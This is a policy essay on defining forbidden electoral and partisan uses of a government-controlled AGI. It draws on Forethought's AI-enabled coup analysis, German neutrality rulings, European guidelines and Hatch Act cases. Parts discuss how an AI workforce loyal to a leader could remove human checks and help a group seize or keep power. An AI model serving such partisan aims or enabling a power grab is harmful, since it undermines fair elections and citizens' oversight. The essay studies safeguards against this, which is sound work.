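# Defining prohibited electoral and partisan uses of a state-controlled AGI

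## State-controlled AGI and the uses in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at their level or above. A state-controlled AGI is one whose use a government directs, whether the government owns the system, runs it with companies or commands it by contract. A government could use the same AGI to explain a new tax to the people who will pay it and to work out how to win the next election. Most people would accept the first use and object to the second. It is difficult to write a rule that separates the two clearly enough for an AI system to follow and for its overseers to check.

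Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities on all decision-making tasks. Its analysis uses a level called "Expert AGI", a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. For a rule on political use, the breadth matters more than the exact percentile, because one AGI could do the work of both a civil servant and a campaign manager, who are normally different people with different employers. Models already on sale can draft letters to voters or sort a list of names by likely turnout, so the problem begins before a system meets any definition of AGI.

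### Who controls the strongest models

In December 2026 the strongest models belong to private companies, and governments use them under contract. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites reports that the US government used Anthropic's model Claude in the Maduro raid in Venezuela and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. An executive order also gives at least some parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Government contracts often require zero data retention, meaning that the company keeps no record of the requests. A contract can therefore give a government a good deal of control over how a model is used, because officials choose the requests and the company often cannot see what they were.

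Fuller control is legally conceivable in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, under which the executive can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and the President can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government took up most of the available computing power in this way, nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, even if it nationalised no companies. She adds that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

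The public discussion in 2026 has mostly been about government shares in AI companies. In June President Trump spoke of making the companies "a partnership in this revolution", and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared his position with that of Senator Bernie Sanders. A month later the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Asked by TIME about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Outright nationalisation was still only a demand at the end of October, when *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman)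 argued for it.

A five percent holding would not by itself let a government decide what a model is used for, so none of this amounts to state control in the sense used here. Forethought's post also treats a government-controlled project as hypothetical, and calls for a plan in case there is ever one. For now, the first form of control a rule would apply to is a government's use of a model under contract.

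### The rule against partisan use

The question arises from a proposal in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. The paper examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It starts from the premise that rulers today depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. In 2024, for example, various South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, as a later Forethought post notes. An AI workforce loyal to a single leader would remove that check, and exclusive access to the best systems would also give the leader an advantage in strategy and persuasion. One skill the paper describes is campaigning well enough to win landslide victories for a favoured candidate, though it says it is unclear how far AI will outdo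 people at this.

That last danger needs no soldiers. A governing party that keeps winning because it alone has the best strategist and the best propagandist has not staged a coup in the ordinary sense. It is closer to what political scientists call backsliding, where people already in office gradually weaken the checks on them. Against this Forethought proposes a rule, and words it in four ways:

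- Among the recommendations to governments, it is that government AI "should not serve partisan interests".
- In a table of candidate rules, governments must limit their use of advanced AI to "legitimate state functions", with several stakeholders overseeing it, and the use should not "consolidate the power of ruling officials".
- For a single centralised national project, there should be formal rules against using AI for "individuals' or parties' political gain".
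- In an appendix, government AI should serve the public and the official role of the institution, and not "the private or political benefit of individuals or political parties".

These phrases would forbid different things, although they look like restatements of one idea. An official who uses a ministry's system to help an opposition candidate serves a partisan interest but does not consolidate the power of the people in charge. A president without a party who uses the system to get round a term limit does consolidate power, but arguably serves no partisan interest. "Political gain" is the broadest phrase. A government that uses an AGI to shorten hospital waiting times will probably gain votes, and presumably nobody wants to forbid that. The prohibited gain must therefore be narrower, perhaps gain that was the aim of the request or gain with no public benefit. The rules do not specify which,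 nor do they specify what makes an interest partisan or who decides whether a state function is legitimate.

It would be unfair to fault the paper for this, since it calls its rules preliminary and says it is very uncertain which ones would work. It leaves others to turn the general principles into contract terms and into model specifications, the documents that state how an AI system should behave and that developers use in training. It also recommends sharing access to strong systems widely and looking for ambiguous cases in advance. It warns that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make them harder to introduce and give a power-seeking leader an easy excuse to remove them. A ban on every request with a political consequence would have this problem, because most of what a government does has political consequences.

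Other work on national projects offers less help. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a project under the direct control of the US government and proposes seven safety features:

- channels for escalating information about risks
- protocols for pausing development
- a board with binding authority
- audit and risk monitoring
- a division for intelligence and crisis planning
- research on verifying treaties
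- a plan for automated research

None of them concerns partisan use. She mentions political parties only when citing a precedent for the board, a nuclear safety agency in which one party can hold at most three of the five seats. She wants the project to prepare for an attempted power grab from inside, but leaves the wider risks of concentrated power outside her scope.

Because of the omission, her board would not review the request if the president's office asked the finished system for a re-election plan. The board would approve large training runs and certain research uses of new models, and she wants to confine it as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses to others.

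Forethought's later post lists safeguards for a government-controlled project, including governance boards drawn from several stakeholders, mandatory external audits and sunset clauses. That list does not include a rule against partisan use either. The closest measure the post mentions is an existing executive order that requires AI systems in the US government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers the content of a system's answers but not whom the answers are for. A model with no ideological slant could still truthfully tell the governing party which voters in a close district are easiest to win over. Two designs are a small sample, but both lack a rule against partisan use, and the April 2025 proposal includes one without defining it.

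### Electoral use and partisan use

Restrictions on a state-controlled AGI need to protect only part of politics, mainly the selection of the people who govern, and to prevent the use of public resources for one side. These are separate concerns and need separate terms. A broader rule could admit AGI to administration and keep it out of politics. Bullock and colleagues follow Woodrow Wilson's 1887 distinction between the two, in which politics covers who decides, who makes the rules and how a country selects these people, and administration covers choices, actions and institutions. But they call the two aspects indistinct, and ministers quite properly make rules every day with the help of their staff.

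An *electoral use* is one meant or likely to change who votes in an election or referendum, how they vote, or who stands as a candidate. A *partisan use* is one that serves a party, candidate or faction instead of a function of the state, whether or not an election is near.

A use of the system can be electoral, partisan or both. If an election commission has the system text every registered voter the address of their polling station, the use is electoral because turnout may well rise, but it serves no party. If a minister has the system screen civil service applicants for loyalty to her party, three years before the next vote, the use is partisan but not electoral. If the president's office has the system write advertisements attacking the president's challenger, the use is both.

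A ban on electoral use alone would therefore miss the loyalty screening and, read literally, would stop the message about polling stations. A ban on partisan use alone would handle both cases correctly, but it would depend entirely on the words "instead of a function of the state", and officials can cite a state function for almost any favour to their own side. The partisan test is also hard to apply to referendums. A government that campaigns for its own treaty in a referendum is clearly making electoral use of whatever tools it employs. Whether that use is also partisan depends on whether persuading the public to support a policy is part of the state's job, and democracies differ on this. The US Hatch Act, which restricts the political activity of federal employees, is one attempt to draw such a line for human staff.

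Multi-party approval would still require a definition of prohibited uses. Under this arrangement, several independent people or bodies must agree before the system carries out a request ("party" here means a participant, who may or may not belong to a political party). Forethought suggests something of this kind for orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and more sign-offs for AI research that uses a great deal of computing power. It is fairly easy to see when those requirements apply, because weapons are recognisable and computing power is measurable. There is no comparable measure of partisanship. A government's system might receive millions of requests a day, too many for approvers to review, so someone has to select the ones they will see. If requesters make the selection, those with something to hide can keep their own requests from review. If the system makes it, it needs a description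 of what to look for, which amounts to the same definition. The approvers need the definition too. Without it, an opposition member with a veto could block a letter about a new benefit simply because the benefit is popular, and an ally of the government could approve a campaign plan as public information.

### Six test requests

The quickest way to test a definition is to apply it to specific requests. A ministry or a president's office could send any of the six requests below to a state-controlled AGI in an ordinary week. None of them names a party, and the official could cite a public purpose for each. Each might also benefit the incumbent, meaning the person or party that holds the office up for election.

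- **(A)** Send every family a letter on a new child benefit eight weeks before an election.
- **(B)** Run an official chatbot that answers citizens' questions about the government's record.
- **(C)** Talk doubtful citizens into supporting a disputed tax reform.
- **(D)** Remind citizens to register to vote, choosing whom to contact first.
- **(E)** Prepare a file on a senator who is blocking a treaty and may run for president.
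- **(F)** Tell the president which of two lawful budgets will be more popular in marginal districts, the ones either side could win.

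## Why a state should not take sides in elections

Anyone who would refuse some of these six requests and grant others needs a reason for the difference. The usual reason is an argument about elections and public money that is much older than AI. It has three steps, and AGI adds a fourth:

1. An election gives the winners authority only if the people in office could have lost it in a fair contest.
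2. A government holds public resources for all citizens, including those who oppose it.
3. A government that spends these resources on one side of an election makes some citizens pay to defeat their own choice.
4. An AGI is so large a resource that breaches which courts once tolerated as minor could decide a contest.

A fair election requires more than an honest vote count. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1977 that an election confers legitimacy only if voters are free both when they form their opinions and when they cast their ballots. As Kliegel explains in *Freedom of Speech for Public Officials vs. the Political Parties' Right to Equal Opportunity* (2017), the Court wanted opinion to pass from the people to the state, not the reverse. The majority may not remove or reduce the minority's chance of becoming the majority. A government can still lose an election in which it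 has an unfair advantage, so the argument requires some view of how much advantage is too much, and courts have disagreed about that.

William Brennan, later a Justice of the US Supreme Court, gave a well-known statement of the claim about public resources in a 1953 case. A New Jersey school board had paid for a booklet that urged residents to "Vote Yes" on a building programme, and Brennan wrote that the board's funds "belong equally to the proponents and opponents of the proposition". Judge Boyce Martin quotes him in a dissent in *Kidwell v. City of Union* (2006) and also addresses the obvious difficulty that citizens pay taxes for many things they dislike, including speech.

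In *Southworth* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that governments will inevitably spend tax money on advocating and defending their own policies. If it were always wrong to make people pay for speech they oppose, no ministry could publish anything controversial. Martin answers that citizens can normally vote the speakers out. A government that campaigns spends citizens' money on weakening that remedy. The objection to making citizens pay therefore depends on the premise about fair contests, and it applies much better to elections than to ordinary government publicity.

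The claim about AGI is a forecast. The older cases often involved small sums. In *Stanson v. Mott*, for example, a California parks department spent a little over $5,000 promoting a bond issue. In *Cook v. Baca* (2000), a federal court in New Mexico saw no real threat in what it called "minimal actions" by local officials. Martin found no evidence, in any of the cases he reviewed, that official speech had crowded out private speech. An AGI could change that by writing to each household separately, answering every reply and revising its letters overnight, which would otherwise take a large paid staff. Whether this would move enough votes to matter depends on how persuasive AI is in practice, though a few votes can decide a close election.

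The size of the resource matters most to people who think, like the New Mexico court, that small breaches are harmless. The German court repeated in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* that equality between parties is a formal right, so any interference with it needs a justification. On that view, a government that used an AGI for its campaign would do wrong even if this changed nobody's vote.

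### The 1977 ruling on government publicity

During the 1976 German election campaign, the government's press office and several ministries distributed millions of leaflets and brochures about their work and the benefits they had provided, and bought newspaper and magazine advertisements listing the government's achievements. The Social Democrats and the liberal FDP were governing in coalition. The opposition Christian Democrats (CDU) challenged this publicity in a type of proceeding that lets constitutional bodies sue one another over their rights, as Kliegel recounts.

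The Court did not forbid government publicity. It reasoned that citizens cannot approve or reject a policy without knowing enough about it, which makes publicity necessary as well as lawful. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, set out the limits in *Rechtmäßigkeitsanforderungen an die Öffentlichkeitsarbeit der Bundesregierung* (2014):

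- The government must keep to matters within its own powers.
- The material must contain no open or hidden advertising for a party, and must not express the government's wish to stay in office.
- If the advertising style clearly outweighs the information, that is a sign of campaigning.
- A rise in the number of publications, or in spending on them, is another sign if it comes shortly before an election and has no pressing occasion.

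Stricter limits begin when the Federal President sets the election date, usually about six months ahead, according to the Law Library of Congress. From then on the government must show the utmost restraint. It may not spend public money on reports of its work or successes, though it may still publish neutral information for urgent reasons. The Court held that the 1976 material violated the principles of democracy, equality of parties, and free and equal elections.

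Letter (A), on the child benefit, would arrive inside this period. A plain notice of how to claim a benefit that starts that month would probably be allowed, but a letter presenting the benefit as a government achievement would not. Ministries can publicise their work much more freely at other times. In 2014 the labour ministry ran a €1.15 million campaign for a pension package that parliament had not yet passed. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste concluded that the lack of a vote did not by itself make the campaign unlawful, because the government may explain its plans as well as its laws.

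Rising expenditure would be a poor warning sign of partisan use of an AGI. In 1976 an auditor could look at the bills for printing and advertising. A government that already runs an AGI could send a million extra emails while spending hardly any more, so overseers would probably have to count messages and requests instead of money.

### Chancellor Merkel's remarks on Thuringia

Later cases extended the rule from publicity to what ministers say. In 2014 the Court rejected a complaint about a minister who had told a newspaper that keeping the far-right NPD out of a state parliament was a top priority. In 2015 it granted an injunction against another minister, whose ministry had posted a call on its homepage to show a "red card" to the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a newer right-wing party. As Kliegel puts it, ministers may compete as party politicians, but not with the means of their office.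 The Court confirmed in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 27 February 2018* that neutrality also applies outside election campaigns.

The fullest statement came in 2022, in a case about remarks by Chancellor Angela Merkel. On 5 February 2020, the parliament of the state of Thuringia had elected Thomas Kemmerich, of the FDP, as head of the state government by 45 votes to 44. The AfD's own candidate received no votes in that round, and people presumed that AfD members had voted for Kemmerich. Members of Merkel's party, the CDU, had also supported him. The next day, during a state visit to Pretoria, Merkel began a press conference with the South African president by making "preliminary remarks" on Thuringia. She called the event unforgivable, said the result had to be undone, and described it as "a bad day for democracy". Two official websites published the transcript, and the AfD sued.

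The Federal Constitutional Court first considered whether Merkel had spoken as Chancellor. It judges this from the viewpoint of a "mature and understanding citizen", and it found that she had, because she spoke at a government press conference, with national flags, during a state visit. She could have made clear that she was speaking as a party politician, but she did not.

The Court then judged whether the remarks took sides by how an objective listener would understand them, not by what Merkel intended. She had mostly criticised her own party, but in doing so she had presented the AfD as a party with which democratic parties may not cooperate. The Court considered this one-sided influence on the competition between parties.

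A government can justify such interference if it protects a constitutional interest of equal weight. The Court recognised two possible interests, the stability of the government and Germany's standing abroad. It gives a chancellor wide discretion over both, but there must be some plausible sign that the interest was at risk. All the coalition parties had already condemned the vote and agreed to meet about it, and there was no evidence that any foreign government had reacted. By five votes to three, the Court found that both the remarks and their publication had violated the AfD's right to equal opportunity. Euronews (2022) reported that the ruling had no direct consequences for Merkel, who had left office by then.

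Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented. In her view, citizens know that a chancellor is also a party politician and do not expect her to be neutral when she governs. They expect neutrality from the administration, for instance in information on health risks or welfare benefits. Setting an agenda and weighing interests are political choices, she argued, and a government that presents them as neutral makes it harder for voters to hold it to account. She would therefore drop the test of content and forbid only the use of public resources for party purposes. She counted money and what it buys as resources, because a governing party that uses them avoids expenses of its own, but she did not count the authority of the office.

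This disagreement matters fairly little for an AGI, because even Wallrabenstein's narrower rule would forbid the system from planning a campaign for the governing party. That work would save the party the cost of consultants and staff. The two sides would disagree about a case like (B), the official chatbot that describes the government's record. The majority would require it to stay objective and leave rival parties alone, while Wallrabenstein would let the government present its own work with an open political slant, at least outside a campaign.

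The Court has since applied equal opportunity to parliament's spending. In February 2023, in *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act of Parliament*, it held that the 2019 federal budget had violated the AfD's rights by providing general grants to political foundations, which do educational work, without a separate statute to govern them. By analogy, if a state ever shared out access to an AGI among parties, it should do so under a law passed for that purpose, not through a budget line or a ministry's discretion.

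### The European guidelines of 2016

Few other courts have developed the principle this far, but international bodies have made recommendations on the same problem. The main text is the *Joint Guidelines for Preventing and Responding to the Misuse of Administrative Resources* (2016). It comes from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The guidelines describe the misuse of public resources in elections as widespread, even in countries with a long democratic tradition, and say that several generations of incumbents and civil servants have come to regard it as normal.

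The *Joint Guidelines* define administrative resources broadly, as the staff, money, facilities and other means that people have through their control of the public sector, together with the prestige and public presence of office. On prestige and public presence, the Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR agree with the German majority rather than with Wallrabenstein. An AGI easily fits the definition because it is public equipment that does the work of public staff. The *Joint Guidelines* mention phones and computers among the resources that officials should not use for campaign events.

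The guidelines recommend a general prohibition in clear terms, complaints to an independent tribunal, and sanctions. In the passage reproduced by the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, the sanctions range from fines to cancelling an election result that irregularities may have affected. The guidelines cover only an electoral period, though this is much longer than the official campaign and can begin with the drawing of constituencies. A minister who had an AGI screen civil servants for party loyalty outside that period might escape them, while the German principle applies all the time. The guidelines are also advice to lawmakers, not binding rules.

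### Objections

Incumbents have an advantage under any rules, but rules can still limit unfair advantages. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts that government action considerably affects the parties' prospects and that a democracy has to live with this. It objects to targeted interference, in which a government uses means available only through office to help or harm a party. Wallrabenstein gives a good reason for this distinction, which is that the last election gave the government the chance to carry out its programme and win votes by doing so. A government may therefore fairly benefit from having shortened hospital waiting times, but not from a free campaign staff, which voters did not choose to give it.

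A neutrality rule might also stop a government from explaining its programme or answering its critics, and voters need to hear it do both. The German rule lets ministers support the government's positions, give information about its plans and rebut criticism, as long as they stay objective. But the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that ministers have no "right to counter-attack" when the criticism is unfair. This limit would be harder to maintain in a system that answers millions of citizens than for a minister, because some of those citizens will praise the opposition or insult the government in their questions.

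American constitutional law is harder to reconcile with the argument. In *Kidwell*, the city of Union, Ohio, campaigned against a citizens' ballot initiative in 1997 and for a fire department tax in 1998. Taxpayers claimed that this violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments, but in September 2006 a federal appeals court ruled for the city by two votes to one. The majority relied on the government speech doctrine, under which a government speaking for itself may choose its message and need not give its opponents space. The majority treated the message in the city's newsletter as the city's own because the newsletter was not a forum open to the public and the city had approved its contents.

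Martin, dissenting, would have allowed the city to inform voters but not to advocate. He argued that if a city may campaign for a fire tax, it is hard to say why it may not campaign for a resolution extending incumbents' terms by one year, by ten, or for life. A federal court in Alabama had earlier made the best argument for the opposite view. It thought it would be strange to let a city decide what it needs and pay for a vote on it, then require the city to keep silent. That argument is reasonable for a fire tax but weak for a resolution extending terms of office.

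*Kidwell* was also a narrow decision, since it concerned ballot measures, not candidates, and only the federal Constitution. According to Martin, most courts that stopped official campaigning did so under state or local law, and Union's own charter authorises spending on information about tax levies but not about the election of candidates. So the US Constitution may well permit much official advocacy, but legislators can still forbid it by statute, and a company could forbid it in its contract with a government that uses its model.

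The political theorist Corey Brettschneider has a different objection to neutrality. He argues that a democratic state should protect hateful speech but should itself argue against it and for the freedom and equality of all citizens. A state can hardly defend those values without criticising the parties that reject them. The Federal Constitutional Court largely agrees. It holds that the government has a duty to defend constitutional principles and deal with anti-constitutional parties, and that a negative assessment of a party is unlawful only if it is arbitrary. Merkel could not rely on this, because she never said that the AfD had an anti-constitutional agenda or explained why votes from its members were bad for democracy.

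A rule for an AGI could include that requirement. The system could argue freely for equal citizenship, but it would have to state constitutional grounds before criticising a named party. The risk is that an incumbent will want to call its main rival a threat to democracy, and an AGI could write persuasive grounds for saying so. Criticism of a named party is therefore a good candidate for multi-party approval.

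Opposition parties can already buy access to strong commercial models, and a government's AGI is less likely to decide an election if its rivals have AI of similar strength. This weakens the claim about scale but not the claims about public money, since the governing party would still be campaigning at the expense of its rivals' supporters. Parity might also not last, particularly if a government took control of most computing power. Even with similar models, a government's system might have access to tax and benefit records that no party could obtain.

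One remedy would be to share the resource. Martin suggests that a city newsletter could give both sides equal space. A state could similarly offer every party the same AGI on the same terms, but it would have to ensure that the government running the system could not read the opposition's requests.

### Neutral between parties, not between policies

A government can be neutral between parties and still take sides on policy. A cabinet that has decided on a tax reform may say that the reform is right and its critics are wrong. Neutrality between parties is therefore no reason to refuse request (C), which asks the AGI to persuade doubtful citizens to support the reform, although there may be other objections to having an AGI do this. The request would breach neutrality if the AGI told citizens that the reform proved the governing party fit for another term, or that the opposition could not be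 trusted with their savings. Ministers can also still take part in party politics. A minister can write a campaign speech with an AI system that her party pays for, as long as she does not use the ministry's system.

The distinction does not work when a policy is itself on the ballot. The German cases concern competition between parties and do not settle what a government may do in a referendum. American courts that have considered ballot measures disagree with one another. Martin's example of longer terms suggests that, at a minimum, a government should not use its AGI to campaign on any measure that would extend its own time in office or its powers.

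The German rulings are harder to apply to private advice because they concern material that the public could see. A court can judge a press conference or a leaflet by how an understanding citizen would read it, but that test does not work for request (F), the forecast of which budget will be more popular in marginal districts, if only the president reads the answer. The principle behind the rulings still applies, since the forecast is an advantage that the president has through the office and a challenger lacks. But the same is true of most civil service advice, so a rule would need a further reason to treat this forecast differently.

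## Partisan political activity: the Hatch Act's test of purpose

The US Constitution may leave governments largely free to campaign, but in 1939 Congress restricted campaigning by federal employees through the Hatch Act. The law relies on a purpose test, under which officials judge conduct by what it is aimed at. They have applied the test to speeches, emails and coffee mugs, so its strengths and gaps are fairly well known.

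### What the Act forbids

Federal regulations define political activity as activity "directed toward the success or failure" of a political party, a candidate for partisan political office or a partisan political group. A civil servant's handing out party leaflets at work counts even if the leaflets lose votes, whereas a doctor's work at a veterans' hospital does not count even if good care makes the government popular. The definition therefore avoids the main difficulty with Forethought's phrase "political gain", which, read literally, would cover popular public services.

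The Act applies to all civilian employees of the executive branch except the President and Vice President. The Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information* sets out what they may not do, and two of the bans matter most for an AGI:

- Employees may not use the power or influence of their position to sway an election.
- Employees may not engage in political activity while on duty, in a federal room or building, in a uniform or official insignia, or in a federally owned or leased vehicle.

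The ban on misusing authority corresponds roughly to electoral use, since it applies only to elections, though at any time and place. The on-duty ban is limited to the listed times and places, but it applies even when no election is near, so it roughly matches partisan use.

Most federal employees may campaign for a party in their own time, because Congress relaxed a much broader ban in 1993 (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Employees of the FBI, the CIA and some other agencies still may not do so, even at home.

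The Act's definition of political activity leaves a large gap because it does not mention ballot measures, and employees may campaign in their own time for or against referendum questions and constitutional amendments. If an official used an AGI at work to promote an amendment abolishing term limits, this would count as political activity only if the aim was to help a party or candidate. A rule on ballot measures should at least stop a government from campaigning to extend its own time in office, and the Act would not reliably do so.

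### How the Office of Special Counsel applies the test

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), a federal agency, advises employees on the Act and investigates complaints. It can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment cases, to discipline an employee. Penalties range from a reprimand or a small fine to dismissal and a ban of up to five years on federal employment. When the offender is a Senate-confirmed appointee or a senior White House officer, OSC sends its findings to the President, who decides what to do.

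On 5 September 2024 OSC, then under Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger, published a batch of decisions. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Hatch Act Enforcement Decisions* (2024) shows where it drew the line:

| Case | Conduct | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Del Toro, Secretary of the Navy | On an official trip abroad, he said he was confident that Americans would "support President Biden for a second term" | Violation, reported to the President |
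| Miguel Cardona, Secretary of Education | He wrote to student loan borrowers that "Republican elected officials" were "siding with special interests" | No violation |
| Signs at federally funded projects | They credited, for example, "President Joe Biden's Bipartisan Infrastructure Law" | No violation |
| A Commerce Department employee | The employee posted twice on Facebook for a local candidate while on duty, once asking for donations | Violation, ten-day unpaid suspension |

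A cabinet secretary's letter attacking the other party in an election year was probably more likely to move votes than two Facebook posts by one employee. But OSC noted that Cardona had not referred to candidates, elections or voting. Although the test is in principle about purpose, OSC seems to look for purpose mainly in explicit references to an election or a candidate. Dellinger added, however, that nobody should take the decision as encouragement to make "unnecessary partisan references".

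Whether work counts as political activity also depends on the kind of group it benefits. OSC decided that work connected with Project 2025, a policy programme for a new administration, was not political activity because the Heritage Foundation, which ran it, is not a partisan political group under the regulations.

### The shutdown messages of autumn 2025

The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, when its funding lapsed. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress but needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass a funding bill. The day before the shutdown, the housing department (HUD) put a red banner and a pop-up message on its website. By the next morning, the banner read "The Radical Left in Congress shut down the government" (Bond, McLaughlin and Fowler, 2025, *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown*). The Justice Department's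 notice read "Democrats have shut down the government" and linked to the department's shutdown plans.

The Education Department went further and changed its employees' automatic email replies. It had given them a neutral template that mentioned only a lapse in appropriations, and many used it. On 1 October Chase Forrester, a deputy chief of staff, replaced their replies with one written in the first person. It thanked the sender for "contacting me" and said that "Democrat Senators" were blocking a "clean" funding bill. Most employees could not change it back because they had lost access to their accounts.

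Not every agency did this. The Interior Department's website, for example, said only that the shutdown had stopped updates, according to The Washington Times (2025). During the 2013 shutdown, President Obama wrote to federal employees blaming Congress, particularly the House of Representatives, but did not mention Republicans.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, filed 11 complaints in the first week. Cronkite News (2025) found that they stalled at first because OSC's Hatch Act unit was on furlough and the Merit Systems Protection Board had closed. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, demanded an investigation. In December the legal organisation Democracy Forward filed another complaint, *Potential violations of the Hatch Act* (2025), which named Forrester. It also objected to a video for airports in which Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem blamed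 Democrats in Congress for the shutdown's effects on airport operations. Some airports had refused to show the video.

HUD Secretary Scott Turner replied that the banner was not propaganda and that he was informing Americans of the consequences of the shutdown. According to press reports repeated in Garcia's letter, from the House Oversight Democrats (2025), a housing official said that the wording was deliberate and that "radical left" is an ideology, not a party.

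This second defence is weak under a genuine purpose test, because an author who picks a label to stay outside the Act has shown that he was thinking about whom the message would hurt. It is much stronger if OSC looks mainly for explicit words. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, saw the label quite differently from the housing official. He told Bond and colleagues that merely mentioning Democrats was probably lawful, but that explicitly blaming the party and referring to the "radical left" might be a violation. Donald Sherman, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), thought the messages violated the spirit of the law but might not technically break it, since they did not mention candidates or elections.

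The Education Department's reply was partly accurate, since the House had passed the bill and Democratic senators were blocking it. But accuracy is not a defence under a purpose test, because a true statement can still be directed toward a party's failure, as in many campaign leaflets.

Garcia's letter relied on an OSC advisory opinion about official agency communications. The letter dated the opinion 5 September 2025, but it was issued a year earlier and was the one that had cleared Cardona. It therefore helped the agencies more than it helped Garcia. If a secretary could tell borrowers that Republicans were siding with special interests, a department could presumably tell website visitors that Democrats had shut down the government. *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions*, the Office of Special Counsel's list of current guidance, still includes the opinion.

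On 25 September 2026, nearly a year after the first banner, OSC declined to discipline the agencies but warned against "derogatory" messages (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*). Under special counsels from two administrations, OSC let off one Democratic secretary and a series of Republican-led departments, each time with a warning. These decisions are consistent, but they leave wide room for official messages that attack a party without mentioning an election. An AGI could produce far more text of this kind than a banner holds.

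### AFGE v. Department of Education

The only complainants to win quickly were the Education Department's own employees, and they did not sue under the Hatch Act. Their union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), argued that the department had violated the First Amendment by forcing its members to speak. Judge Christopher Cooper agreed on 7 November 2025, while the shutdown was still going on. His reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025) had three main steps:

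1. *Attribution.* People who received the reply saw a particular employee's name and address, and people normally write their own out-of-office messages. They might reasonably think that the employee had written or endorsed it.
2. *Official duties.* A government may tell employees what to say as part of their jobs. But explaining the politics of a shutdown was not part of these employees' jobs, even if setting an automatic reply was.
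3. *Balance.* The employees had a strong interest in not voicing views they rejected, and in appearing neutral. The department had identified no legitimate interest on the other side.

The department had already replaced "me" with "the Department employee you have contacted" in the message on 6 October, after the union threatened to seek a restraining order. Cooper held that this was not enough, because the employee's name still appeared with the message. He ordered the department to remove the partisan language for the union's members, or for everyone affected if it could not technically separate them. The docket listed no appeal by July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education*.

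Cooper cited the Hatch Act to show how much federal employees have at stake in being neutral, but did not decide whether anyone had broken it. He accepted that political officials are "free to blame whomever they wish for the shutdown", as long as they do not make civil servants do it for them.

That ground would give almost no protection against partisan output from an AGI. An AI system has no recognised First Amendment right to stay silent, and if it answered the public in the department's name, readers would attribute the answers to the department. In a footnote, Cooper considered a similar case, in which an employee adds a banner blaming "Radical Left" Democrats to an agency's website. He doubted that the employee could sue, because visitors would not take the banner for the employee's own opinion. A civil servant would probably still have a claim if an AGI wrote partisan messages under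 her name, but a department could avoid that by leaving names out.

The case also depended on people who objected. One employee noticed the partisan reply in time and restored the neutral one, but later found that the department's version was going out again. Eighteen people gave statements under pseudonyms. If an AGI had been answering the department's email, there would have been no unwilling author and possibly no witness. This is a small example of a check that Forethought worries about losing, which is rulers' need for other people's cooperation.

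### How the meaning changes with the enforcer

The Act's definition of political activity stayed the same between 2018 and 2026, but OSC's interpretation of it changed. According to FEDweek, OSC advised in late 2018 that arguing at work for or against impeaching President Trump could be political activity because he had already declared that he would run again. After the 2020 election, it advised that such arguments no longer counted as political activity.

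The treatment of campaign souvenirs changed twice in a year. Since at least 2000, OSC had advised that an employee could not display a presidential candidate's mug at work before the election but could do so afterwards. In May 2024 Dellinger replaced this with a year-round ban, which OSC's *Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC’s Hatch Act Enforcement* presented as consistent with the existing ban on party items. OSC withdrew the new ban in April 2025, after Dellinger had left. OSC's *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025) gave both constitutional and practical reasons, including that staff had ended up deciding whether an item was lawful by asking if its owner had bought it at a campaign rally or at an inauguration.

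Dellinger's opinion had also included advice on policy discussions at work. It said that using a phrase associated with a party was not necessarily a violation, especially if the phrase had a legitimate connection to a government programme, but that the risk was greater close to an election. OSC withdrew this advice too, because it had "created confusion". The withdrawal is unfortunate, since an AGI that drafts policy papers would need guidance on this point.

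Other changes affected who could be punished, not what the Act's words meant. Dellinger had wanted to bring cases against White House officers before the Board, but in April 2025 OSC went back to reporting them to the President. It also stopped filing new cases against former employees, then resumed that December after one of the Board's judges confirmed its jurisdiction, as OSC's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Regarding Jurisdiction Over Former Employees* (2025) explains.

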